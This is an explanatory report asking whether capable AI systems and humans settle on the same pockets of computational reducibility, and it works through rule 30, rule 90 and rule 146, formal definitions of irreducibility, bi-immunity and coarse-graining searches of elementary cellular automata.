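# Whether capable AI and humans converge on the same pockets of computational reducibility

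## The question and the terms it uses

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who coined the term, holds that such processes are common in nature, but that each contains "pockets of reducibility", aspects that a shortcut can predict even though no shortcut predicts the whole. In his view, people cope with an unpredictable world because their concepts pick out these pockets. His May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* gives the word "rock" as an example. The word covers many different images, and a person who has it can ignore most of what distinguishes them.

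An AI system that predicts well presumably does something similar. The question is whether it has to settle on the same pockets as people. If it does, its concepts should be ones that people already hold or could learn. If it doesn't, it may predict from regularities that no person has noticed, and more computing power may let it use some that no person could.

Mathematicians have already met a version of the problem. AI laboratories have lately published many papers that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) calls "almost impenetrable to human minds". CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician, describes a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, that runs to roughly 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet finished checking. Readers may be unable to follow a proof because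 it is very long, even if its terms are familiar, or because it depends on a few ideas for which no mathematician has a name. Only the second difficulty raises the question about concepts, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one they face. According to Wolfram (2026), in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, this is because language models represent the ideas in millions of papers and books in a form that science does not yet understand.

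### A rule worked by hand

Most of the exact results on irreducibility concern cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, each by the same fixed rule applied to its neighbourhood. In the simplest family the cells form a row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and each looks only at itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight patterns, and a rule must assign a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, as MathWorld explains. They go by the name of elementary rules and carry numbers from 0 to 255. Here is rule 30:

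| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number is simply the bottom line of the table, 00011110, read in binary. Start with one black cell in an endless white row. The white cell to its left sees 001 and turns black. The black cell sees 010 and stays black, and the white cell to its right sees 100 and turns black. That gives 111. In the next step the five cells that matter see 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which gives 11001. Going on in the same way produces the rows that MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists:

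```
row 0        1
row 1       111
row 2      11001
row 3     1101111
row 4    110010001
```

With black as 1 and white as 0, the middle cells of successive rows are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, with no evident pattern. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offers prizes for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether the column ever becomes periodic. The paper reports from direct simulation that it does not within the first billion steps, but ruling it out entirely would take a proof. Another question is how much computation it takes to find a given cell of the column, which is close to asking whether the column is irreducible. Rule 30 is therefore a useful example of suspected but unproven irreducibility.

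In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram writes that the only way to predict an irreducible system is to go through almost as many steps as the system itself takes. For an idealised planet, by contrast, he notes that a formula gives the position at any date. Irreducibility also differs from chaos, where prediction fails because small errors about the starting state grow. Rule 30 has no such errors, because the table and the single black cell are all the information there is. A predictor who has all of it may still have no quicker way to find the millionth row than to compute the rows before it.

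Part of the millionth row is easy to predict, however. From row 2 onwards, every row begins 110, and the fourth cell from the left end is white in even rows and black in odd rows. The table shows why this pattern continues. The fourth cell of a new row depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the row above. The second and third are 1 and 0, so the three cells are either 100, which yields 1, or 101, which yields 0. The fourth cell therefore flips at every step (and the same kind of check shows that the opening 110 reproduces itself). We can therefore work out that row 1,000,000 begins 1100 without simulating the rows before it. This is a small pocket of reducibility, which gives only four of the row's 2,000,001 cells and no information about the middle column.

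### Descriptions that leave things out

The pocket at the edge of rule 30 covers only a few cells. A more useful kind of pocket covers the whole row in less detail. A *coarse-graining* is a description that groups many detailed states into one coarse state and has its own rule for what happens next. The *projection* is the function that maps each detailed state to its coarse state.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld illustrate both with rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. They divide the row into pairs of cells, and the projection makes a pair black if both of its cells are black and white otherwise. The pairs then also follow rule 128, except that each step for the pairs takes two steps of the cells: two steps later, a pair is black exactly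 when it and both neighbouring pairs were black. Someone who cares only about the pairs can therefore use the rule for pairs to predict them without error, and doesn't need to track the cells.

Not every grouping allows this. Suppose the projection called a pair black if *at least one* of its cells was black. Three black pairs in a row might then be six black cells, and the middle pair would still be black after two steps. They might also be alternating white and black cells, and the middle pair would turn white. The same coarse description leads to different outcomes, so no rule based only on the pairs' colours can be right in both cases. A coarse-graining counts as a pocket because its coarse description is enough to predict its own later states, which is not true of every way of summarising the cells.

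Outside cellular automata, the standards for reducibility are looser. An *abstraction* is a reusable summary that keeps, at least approximately, what matters for prediction and drops the rest. "Big cats" is an abstraction over lions and tigers because some claims apply to all of them. Wolfram holds that any useful abstraction reflects a pocket of reducibility, since it lets a thinker reach a conclusion without working through every detail. *Bounded predictors* are the people, animals and machines that need such summaries because their time, memory and data are limited.

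### The argument for convergence

With these terms the case for expecting AI concepts to be comprehensible runs as follows.

1. Much of the world is computationally irreducible.
2. A bounded predictor cannot run the world step by step, so it must rely on pockets of reducibility.
3. The pockets belong to the world and not to the predictor.
4. The useful pockets are few enough, or ranked clearly enough, that capable predictors choose the same ones.
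5. Human concepts are among these.
6. So the concepts of a capable AI are comprehensible to people.

This list is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to conclude from irreducibility that machines will be comprehensible. Nobody in the literature discussed here defends exactly this list, and its steps are of quite different kinds.

The first step is a broad empirical claim. Wolfram says that there can be no easy theory for almost any behaviour that seems complex to us. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the corresponding claim about cellular automata as a hypothesis based on his numerical experiments. The next section, on what irreducibility forbids a predictor and what it allows, gives the formal definitions and tests the first two steps together. The second step is attractive because people rarely want to know every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *On computational irreducibility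 and the predictability of complex physical systems* that complex systems can be predictable because in practice one seeks only coarse information. But this step establishes only that a predictor needs *some* pocket.

Step 3 is true in one sense and doubtful in another. The fourth cell of rule 30 alternates regardless of who observes it. But the details a predictor can discard may not depend on the system alone. Some have no effect on the long-run behaviour, so any predictor can drop them. Others do affect it, and can be dropped only because the chosen description doesn't register their effect. Israeli and Goldenfeld remark that "redundant" becomes a subjective term in such cases, because it depends on which aspects of the system one wants to capture. The section on how coarse-graining makes part of an irreducible system predictable examines this with automata for which the answer is exact.

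The argument depends mostly on step 4. Wolfram holds that an irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets, and if he is right, they can't be "few enough" to produce convergence. Some pockets would instead have to rank so far above the rest, by being easier to find or more useful, that any sensible predictor would take them first. Two sections cover why predictors might settle on the same regularities and why they might settle on different ones. A third covers whether this ranking stays the same as computing power grows.

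Step 5 is tested against experiments in the section on which regularities trained neural networks find. A network and a person might well converge on edges and colours but differ on every higher-level regularity.

The last step is a substantive one, and the section on whether people can understand the regularities a machine uses discusses it. The *effort of finding* a regularity, meaning the computation needed to discover it, is different from the *effort of using* it once it is known. Universal computation, the idea that one machine can carry out any computation given the right program, took far more effort to find than it takes to use. Wolfram observes that it arose remarkably late in human history, and it is now quite easy to explain. Combinators, a scheme for building all of computation out of a few abstract operations, have been around for more than a century, but by his account most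 people still find them almost impenetrable. People might likewise fail to use a pocket they share with a machine, if working with it takes more memory than they have. They might also learn from a machine a concept they would never have reached by themselves, in which case the conclusion still holds even though steps 4 and 5 fail.

### What "the same" can mean

The argument speaks of predictors choosing "the same" pockets, and two descriptions of one system can stand in three relations.

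They can be *identical* apart from the names. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, assign different numbers to the same temperatures, and each can be computed from the other.

One projection can be a *refinement* of another. Given a temperature in degrees and an agreed threshold, anyone can say whether the water is hot or cold, but nobody can recover the degrees from "hot". A projection P assigns a coarse state P(s) to every detailed state s, and P refines Q if some function g satisfies Q(s) = g(P(s)) for every s. In the example, g merges temperatures by sending both 60 degrees and 70 degrees to "hot". If P refines Q and Q refines P, the two are identical.

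It is also possible that neither refines the other. If you know only that a toy brick is red, you can't tell whether it is a cube, and vice versa.

All three relations occur among descriptions of three neighbouring cells. The number of black cells and the number of white cells are identical descriptions. The number of black cells refines the description that records only whether any cell is black. But it has neither relation to the colour of the middle cell, because 100 and 010 have the same count but different middle cells, while 010 and 110 have the same middle cell but different counts.

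How well people can understand the AI's description depends heavily on which description refines the other. If the human description refines the AI's, people can already work out the AI's concept and only have to learn which distinctions to ignore. If the AI's description refines the human one, people can follow it roughly but miss the distinctions that make it predict better. If neither refines the other, as when the AI tracks shape and people track colour, using colour words more carefully will not help people understand the AI's concept.

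The definition puts no limit on how hard g may be to compute. The complete state of every cell refines every description, so a machine that merely stored that state would count as having refined all human concepts. A refinement is informative about shared concepts only if the merging function g takes little computation compared with running the system.

Wolfram can be read as supporting either side. In the 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he suggests that a larger brain-like system might necessarily draw on reducibility in a way that people could still talk about. He also expects that two brains that divide up colours differently could translate between their schemes, as long as both live in similar environments. Yet the same essay says that most of the concepts inside today's neural networks have no word in any human language, and that humans have climbed one of many possible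 towers of abstraction. *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* also offers support for both sides: "robust concepts" can survive translation from one mind to another, but an observer unlike us might coarse-grain the world so differently that it never experienced continuous space. The 2025 essay says of AI minds that "We may well not recognize what they're doing", and adds that where people do recognise something, they will mostly be sampling the parts aligned with minds like theirs. If so, a list of machine concepts that people have recognised is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because it leaves out the concepts they failed to recognise.

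## What computational irreducibility forbids a predictor and what it allows

The argument for convergence begins with the claims that much of the world is irreducible and that a bounded predictor must therefore rely on pockets of reducibility. Wolfram defines a system as irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes. He explains why such systems should exist with his Principle of Computational Equivalence. *Can AI Solve Science?* treats everything that happens as a computation, including a system's behaviour and the attempts of a person or an AI to predict it. According to the principle, these computations are at most equivalent in sophistication, so a predictor can't expect to be more sophisticated than the system and has no systematic way of jumping ahead of it.

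Even if a system and its predictor are equally sophisticated, they don't necessarily need equally many steps, because two computers can solve exactly the same problems at very different speeds. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the string's length if it has one tape, but only in proportion to the length if it has two. For a thousand letters, that is very roughly a million steps against a thousand. The philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, also objects that Wolfram doesn't make clear what he means by the number of steps or give a formal proof.

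### A stricter definition

Zwirn and Delahaye set out to define irreducibility more precisely. They argue that it can't be a property of a single outcome, because the fastest program for any one outcome just prints it. The definition has to concern a single program that produces row n for any given n. They also reject the requirement that such a program pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton. A program could compute the negative of each row of rule 30, with black and white swapped, and reverse the colours only at the end. It would produce none of rule 30's actual rows until the last one, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

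Their definition accounts for such disguises. A simulator is a program that writes down row 1, row 2 and so on up to row n. A program *approximates* a simulator if, on its way to row n, it writes down a note for each earlier row from which a fixed procedure can quickly recover that row. "Quickly" means that, as n grows, the recovery time becomes negligible compared with the average time the best simulator spends on a row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n approximates a simulator.

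Zwirn and Delahaye use this to prove that no program can beat the best simulator of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that finds row n leaves notes from which rows can be recovered. We can change the program so that it pauses at each note, recovers the row and writes it down. The changed program is a simulator, and its pauses take negligible time in total compared with the best simulator's run. If the original program were faster than the best simulator by an ever-growing factor, the changed one would be too, which is impossible because it is itself a simulator.

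A predictor could stay ahead of an irreducible system by a large constant factor, but its advantage could not keep growing without limit the further ahead it looked. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a standard theorem that, for any computation whose running time grows faster than n, there is another machine that does it in a thousandth of the steps, or a millionth, once n is large enough.

### Which automata are irreducible?

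Zwirn and Delahaye start each elementary rule from a single black cell and sort the rules by how the computation needed to run them compares with the computation needed for the best direct method.

| Rule | Cost of running it to row n grows as | Cost of finding row n directly grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the black cell stays put) | n | constant |
| 2 (a sloping black line) | n | n |
| 90, 158 | n² | n |
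| 30, 110 | n² | unknown |

Only the last line can contain irreducible rules, and Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any explicit example meets their definition. Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still lists a rigorous proof for rule 110 as work to be done. His *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also notes earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents the problem.

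Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 has a related property, universality, which means that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Some functions take about n² log² n steps to compute, and no machine can compute them in n². A universal machine can run the programs for these functions, so a large enough speed-up of the machine would compute them in fewer steps than they require. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

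But this limit applies to a universal machine across all the programs it can run. One of those programs prints zeros forever, and its output is easy to predict. Rule 110 could likewise be universal and still have a shortcut from a particular starting row, such as a single black cell. Wolfram observes that one can skip ahead in rule 110 for a limited number of steps wherever only a few well-separated structures are present.

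For rule 30 even universality is unproven, and *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) treats a related kind of completeness, for an extended version of the rule, as a conjecture. Mathematicians have ruled out some particular shortcuts. As Wolfram recounts, Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Rule 30 sets a cell's next colour to its left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR its right neighbour), where XOR gives black if exactly one input is black and OR gives black if at least one is. Two adjacent columns therefore determine the column to their left, then the next, and so on. If the two columns repeated every p steps from some point on, every column further left would too. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than p steps after that point and then turns black when the pattern reaches it, which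 contradicts the repetition.

Jen's theorem leaves open whether a single column, such as the middle one, can become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest case, a column that stays one colour forever, for every start with a finite, non-zero number of black cells. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very fast shortcuts. It shows that a device with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of n, last digit first, and output the colour of the middle cell in row n. The paper notes that its results don't answer Wolfram's prize questions.

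Even a positive answer to the prize question about computational effort would not establish irreducibility in the strict sense. Wolfram asks whether finding the nth middle cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n, whereas running the rule takes effort that grows as n². Proving that lower bound would not rule out a shortcut that finds the millionth cell in about a million operations instead of about a trillion.

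### A shortcut that the eye misses

The table lists rule 90 among the rules with a shortcut. Under rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours. Suppose five neighbouring cells are a, b, c, d, e. After one step, b becomes a XOR c, and d becomes c XOR e. After two steps, the middle cell is the XOR of those two values, (a XOR c) XOR (c XOR e). The two c's cancel, which leaves a XOR e. Two steps of rule 90 are therefore the same as one step with neighbours two places away. Doubling again gives four steps and four places, and after ten doublings, or 1,024 steps, a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

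Finding that cell step by step takes 2,047 cell updates for the first step, 2,045 for the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 1,024 squared, or 1,048,576. Skipping the cells that don't affect the result would roughly halve this. The shortcut takes one XOR. It takes more when the number of steps isn't a power of two, but it still works. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so six jumps suffice, and the cell is the XOR of 64 starting cells.

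When rule 90 starts from a single black cell, its pattern is visibly nested because partial copies of the start reappear at rows 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as Rowland explains in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006). When it starts from a row of coin flips, the pattern looks random. Each row is also statistically random, since the XOR of two independent fair coin flips is another fair coin flip. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that with such a start each cell is black with probability exactly 1/2 at every step. The proof covers every elementary rule in which changing the left neighbour always changes the new cell, including rules 30 and 90. The shortcut for rule 90 works however random the starting row is.

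This matters for step 1 of the argument because Wolfram's case that irreducibility is common relies partly on the fact that our normal methods of perception and analysis find few regularities in complex behaviour. He concedes that he has found one class of systems that don't look simple but are reducible, though he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. He may be right, but a search that relies on what people can recognise is badly suited to estimating how many systems have regularities that people miss.

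Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30. The OR in its formula stops the terms from cancelling in pairs, so the formula for a cell in terms of the starting cells grows instead of simplifying. A long failure to find a shortcut is evidence that there is none, but it is weaker than a proof. 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, has surely had more scrutiny than rule 30. Computer scientists widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Hundreds of papers build on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that would refute the hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a proof-checking program has verified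 a slightly weaker version of the result, still strong enough for a refutation, and that the two computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

### Exact prediction and useful prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even a proof that rule 30 is irreducible would forbid much less than people assume. He disputes philosophers such as Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who define emergent phenomena as those that we can predict only by simulation. He examines the main ways of defining irreducibility precisely.

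One definition of irreducibility, which Tabatabaei Ghomi considers closest to Wolfram's own, rests on the halting problem, the fact that no single algorithm can tell for every possible input whether a universal machine will ever stop. But many separate algorithms might each give the right answer for a broad range of inputs. Definitions based on speed, such as Zwirn and Delahaye's, concern how running time grows in the long run, so they don't settle which program is faster over short runs. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a program that counts the descendants of one bacterium by adding them one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. A program that doubles the total in each generation is much faster in the long run, but he constructs a slow version of it that takes longer than the one-by-one program until the tenth generation. A third definition equates irreducibility with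 NP-hardness, a property of problems for which nobody has a fast exact method, such as finding the shortest round trip through many towns. Many fast approximate methods exist for such problems. Coarse-graining can also make prediction easier, since a coarser description of an irreducible automaton may follow a simple rule.

He concludes that, on each reading, irreducibility rules out only prediction that works in all cases, over unlimited time or with unlimited precision. No science predicts to that standard. Weather forecasters measure success by degrees, for instance with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. For a yes-or-no event, it runs from 0 (certain and right every time) to 2 (certain and wrong every time). In his example, two forecasters both get 60% of days right. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48,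 and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66. Always saying 50% would score 0.5, so the first forecaster's slight knowledge improves the score, but the second's overconfidence more than cancels that gain.

Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that a system can be unpredictable to a maximal standard without being unpredictable in general, but such a system may still have no good approximate forecast. Of the first billion cells in rule 30's middle column, 500,025,038 are black, by Wolfram's count, so always guessing black is right 50.0025% of the time. Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random integers in versions before 6.0, according to MathWorld, and rule 30 would have been a poor choice if there were a publicly known method that predicted much better with little computation. An automaton that is irreducible in the strict sense could still allow a method that uses little computation to get 99 cells in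 100 right, or no such method might work. Knowing only that a system is irreducible doesn't tell us which is true, and that is usually what people want to know when they ask whether an AI could predict a complex system.

Step 2 of the argument, that a bounded predictor must rely on pockets, therefore needs rewording. A bounded predictor can simulate an irreducible system directly until its computing resources run out, and sometimes that is long enough. It also needs regularities even where nothing is irreducible. Nobody can track every molecule of the air in a room, whether or not a shortcut for computing their motion exists. The argument can still claim that anyone who predicts further than they can simulate relies on some regularity, exact or statistical. This weaker claim hardly depends on step 1. It is plausible, but it supports convergence less than the original did, because including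 approximate regularities gives predictors more to choose from, and two predictors can make different trade-offs. One might accept errors in rare cases to be precise in common ones, while another might accept vagueness everywhere to avoid ever being badly wrong.

### Are there infinitely many pockets?

In *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram says the key fact that makes science possible is that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility. There are always "certain aspects of a system", he says, about which one can say something with limited computational effort. He doesn't derive this claim from the Principle of Computational Equivalence in that essay, and whether it is true depends on what counts as an aspect.

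If any aspect of a system counts, the claim that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility is true but nearly trivial. For example, the colour of the middle cell in row 1,000 of rule 30 is an aspect of the system, and a program that just prints the right colour predicts it with almost no computation. The same is true of the middle cell in every later row. Every deterministic system has infinitely many pockets of this kind, but they are useless to anyone who doesn't already know the answers.

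A more demanding reading fixes one yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances, such as whether the middle cell of row n is black. A pocket is then a fast procedure that picks out infinitely many instances and answers them all correctly. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length. Some questions in complexity theory have no such pocket. A question is *P-bi-immune* if no fast procedure can pick out infinitely many instances whose answers are all yes, or infinitely many whose answers are all no. Pavan and Selman, in *Bi-Immunity Separates Strong NP-Completeness Notions*, credit José Balcázar and Uwe Schöning (1985) with proving that bi-immunity is the same as being slow almost everywhere, meaning that every program that answers the question correctly exceeds any such limit on all but finitely many instances. Such questions exist even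 among those that a computer can answer in exponential time, and Balcázar, Díaz and Gabarró (1990), in *Bi-Immunity and Complexity Cores*, construct one with a still stronger property.

A simple construction shows how this is possible. We list all the fast procedures that pick out instances, then go through the instances in order, assigning each a yes or a no. For each instance, we look near the top of the list for the first procedure that picks it but doesn't yet have both answers among its picks. We give the instance an answer that procedure is missing, or a no if there is no such procedure. Any procedure that picks infinitely many instances eventually has both a yes and a no among its picks.

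A machine could work through the instances and print the answers one after another. It would be deterministic and have a finite program, but no fast procedure could reliably predict infinitely many of its answers. On the demanding reading, then, Wolfram's claim does not hold for every question one can ask about a system. This is the report's own inference, and neither Wolfram nor the complexity theorists draw it. The machine is designed only to defeat fast procedures, and nobody has shown that rule 30 or anything in nature behaves like it. Other aspects of the machine are easy to predict, such as the order in which it takes the instances. Graded prediction also remains possible. If the construction looks only at the first m procedures for an instance of m binary digits, at most 100 of the more than 10³⁰ instances with up to 100 digits get the answer yes. A forecaster who always says no will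 then almost never be wrong, but can't tell which instances are the exceptions.

Rule 30 itself has an infinite, non-trivial family of pockets. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) proves that the colours of the cells any fixed number of places in from the right-hand end of each row repeat. For the cell k places in, the period divides the smallest power of two that is at least as large as the (k+2)th Fibonacci number (the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it). Ten places in, the Fibonacci number is 144, so the period divides 256. The cell ten places from the end of row 1,000,000 therefore has the same colour as the one ten places from the end of row 64, and running 64 rows is enough to find it.

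These pockets have a natural order, based on how much computation they take to use. At twenty places in, the bound on the period is 32,768 steps, and at a hundred it exceeds 10²¹. A predictor with more computing power can use more of them, and any predictor that examined the right-hand edge would presumably find those requiring the least computation first, which is the kind of ranking required for step 4. But the middle cell of row n lies n places in, where the bound is far larger than n, so none of these pockets provides a shortcut to the middle column.

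## How coarse-graining makes part of an irreducible system predictable

A coarse-graining describes the whole row, unlike the pockets at the edge of rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld devised a mechanical way to search for one. Suppose the cells follow some rule A. We choose a block size N and cut the row into blocks of N cells. We then choose a projection P, which assigns a coarse colour to every pattern a block can have. A block of three cells has eight possible patterns, so with two coarse colours there are 2⁸ = 256 projections, or 254 without the two that give every block the same colour.

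Then we check whether the coarse colours follow a rule. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the state of a block after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours. We take every possible row of 3N cells, run A for N steps and record the coarse colour of the middle block. If rows whose three blocks start with the same coarse colours always produce the same middle colour, the results form the table of a coarse rule B. If two such rows produce different colours, B would need two outputs for the same input, so the attempt fails for that choice of N and P.

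A successful choice satisfies the following condition for every starting row s:

P(Aᴺ(s)) = B(P(s))

Here Aᴺ(s) is the row after N steps of A, and P applies to every block in the row. On the left we run A for N steps and then apply P, while on the right we apply P first and then run the coarse rule once. If the two sides agree for every starting row, they also agree after any number of coarse steps, because the row after N steps of A is itself a possible starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld require exact agreement and don't allow even rare errors.

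A coarse-graining saves some computation whatever the coarse rule B is. One coarse cell stands for N cells and one coarse step for N steps, so each coarse update replaces N² ordinary ones. But this is only a constant-factor speedup, which even an irreducible system can allow. Predicting far ahead without running every coarse step requires B itself to be reducible.

### Rule 146 by hand

Rule 146 turns a cell black if its neighbourhood was 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. From a random start it produces a pattern that looks random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call the rule potentially irreducible. They take blocks of three cells and count a block as black only if all three cells are black.

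Suppose three neighbouring cells are now black. One step earlier, the middle cell's neighbourhood was 001, 100 or 111, where 1 means black. If it was 001, the right cell's neighbourhood was 010 or 011, so the right cell would now be white. If it was 100, the left cell's neighbourhood was 010 or 110, so the left cell would now be white. The middle cell's neighbourhood was therefore 111. That means the left cell's neighbourhood was 011 or 111, and only 111 produces a black cell. The same reasoning applies on the right, so all five cells that determine these three were black one step earlier.

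Those five cells contain three overlapping triples. Applying the argument to each triple shows that seven cells were black two steps earlier, and nine cells three steps earlier. Conversely, nine black cells leave at least seven after one step, then five, then three. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128.

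Rule 128 is easy to predict because a coarse cell is black after t coarse steps exactly when it and the t coarse cells on each side were black at the start. To find out whether a block of rule 146 will be solid black after 3,000 steps, we only need to check whether 6,003 cells of the starting row are all black. Running the rule cell by cell would take about nine million updates.

The block size matters. The coarse-graining fails if we use pairs instead and count a pair as black only when both of its cells are black. The rows 00 11 00 and 01 11 10 then have the same coarse description: white, black, white. But after two steps of rule 146, the middle pair is 11 in the first row and 00 in the second, so a coarse rule would have to produce both black and white from the same input. Two adjacent black cells, unlike three, can come from the pattern 1001, and the coarse description doesn't contain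 enough information to tell when that will happen.

The exact prediction for blocks of three is also limited. If we choose the starting row by coin flips, the chance that a given block is black is 1 in 512 after three steps and about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸ after thirty. The coarse row soon turns almost entirely white and stays that way, while the cells underneath go on producing a complicated pattern. Wherever no three adjacent black cells remain, rule 146 acts like rule 18, which turns a cell black only when the cell and its two neighbors read 001 or 100. Israeli and Goldenfeld list rule 18 as potentially irreducible too. Their coarse-graining lets us predict exactly how large black regions shrink, but once those regions are gone, we can use it to predict only that they won't come back.

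### Which rules have a coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all 256 elementary rules in two ways. First, they tried every projection onto two colours for blocks of up to four cells. There are 65,534 such projections for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five. The second method allows more than two coarse colours. It starts by giving two block patterns the same colour. If two rows with the same coarse description then produce different outcomes, the method merges those outcomes too, and it repeats this until no such conflict remains or everything has merged into a single colour. Trying every initial pair is guaranteed to find a coarse-graining if one exists at that block size.

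Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 240 include rules from all four of Wolfram's informal classes: automata that settle into a steady state, those that become periodic or nested, those that look random, and those in which localised structures move and interact. When one elementary rule was coarse-grained into another, the coarse rule never looked more complex than the original.

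The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the failures came from "limited computing power or from something deeper", but they suspected computing power.

In a later search, described in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) assign colours to block patterns one at a time and abandon a partial assignment as soon as it produces a contradiction. They estimate that trying every projection at N = 7 would take about 10²⁷ years at a millisecond each, but their method finished on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings of one elementary rule by another, all with blocks of five or six cells and none that first appeared at seven. The 16 rules still had none. Song and Grochow leave open whether these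 rules have any coarse-graining at all, and note that mathematicians still need methods to prove that one elementary rule can't coarse-grain another at any block size.

Their search covered only coarse rules that are themselves elementary. In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) didn't fix the coarse rule in advance, and found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. They call rules without a coarse-graining "irreducible", which is a different property from the irreducibility defined in the previous section. Dzwinel and Magiera's 2015 paper is titled *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but Song and Grochow, who cite it, still count the status of the 16 rules as an open question.

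The simplest kind of coarse-graining leads to rule 0, which turns every cell white. Song and Grochow explain that a rule has such a coarse-graining exactly when some block pattern never appears after N steps. The projection then colours that pattern black and every other pattern white, so the coarse row is white from the first step on.

None of the 16 rules has such a pattern at any block size. Under rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's new colour. We can therefore construct a previous row for any pattern by picking the row's two rightmost cells freely, then working leftwards and choosing each further cell to give the colour we want. Repeating this takes us back as many steps as we like. Rule 45 works the same way, and in rules 106 and 154 the right neighbour has this effect, so we work rightwards instead. If any of the 16 has a coarse-graining, it must therefore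 be of a less trivial kind. This property doesn't rule one out, since rule 90 has it too and coarse-grains to itself.

### What a coarse-graining throws away

Some of the detail that a coarse-graining discards is what Israeli and Goldenfeld call *irrelevant*, meaning that it makes no difference to any cell N steps later. Under rule 128, for example, an isolated black cell disappears after one step, so the patterns 010 and 000 lead to the same next row, whatever surrounds them. Merging the two patterns therefore loses nothing that could affect later rows.

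The coarse-graining of rule 146 by rule 128 discards *relevant* detail, which is detail that makes a difference to the cells. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one three-cell segment of a starting row with another that also counts as white, the two patterns of cells differed over an ever-larger area, but their coarse descriptions stayed identical at every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld compare this to a chaotic system that ends up circling one of two regions. A description that records only which region the system circles can be perfectly reliable, even though two starts with the same description may follow completely different paths.

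This matters for step 3 of the argument for convergence, which says that pockets belong to the world and not to the predictor. Any predictor can drop irrelevant detail, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a coarse rule that drops nothing else must still reproduce all of the system's possible long-run behaviour, so it remains as complex as the original. A coarse rule can be much simpler only if the projection discards relevant detail. Predictors may differ on whether that loss is acceptable, so they may not agree on the compression that makes a complicated system easy to predict.

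### Why larger blocks should help

Israeli and Goldenfeld found more coarse-grainings than they expected, even though the condition on P and B has to hold for so many starting rows at once. Their explanation is that the rule for blocks is much less varied than it looks. For blocks of two cells, its table has 64 entries of two cells each, or 128 binary digits. For blocks of ten, it has more than a billion entries of ten cells each. Yet a short program can generate either table from the eight digits of the original rule. The larger the blocks, the more regular the table is for its size, and they conjecture that these regularities make valid projections possible.

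About a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining when cells are grouped in pairs and each pair is mapped to one of two coarse colours. A pair has four possible states, so the rule for pairs is a four-colour rule. But when Israeli and Goldenfeld drew four-colour rules at random, only about one in 16 million had a valid projection.

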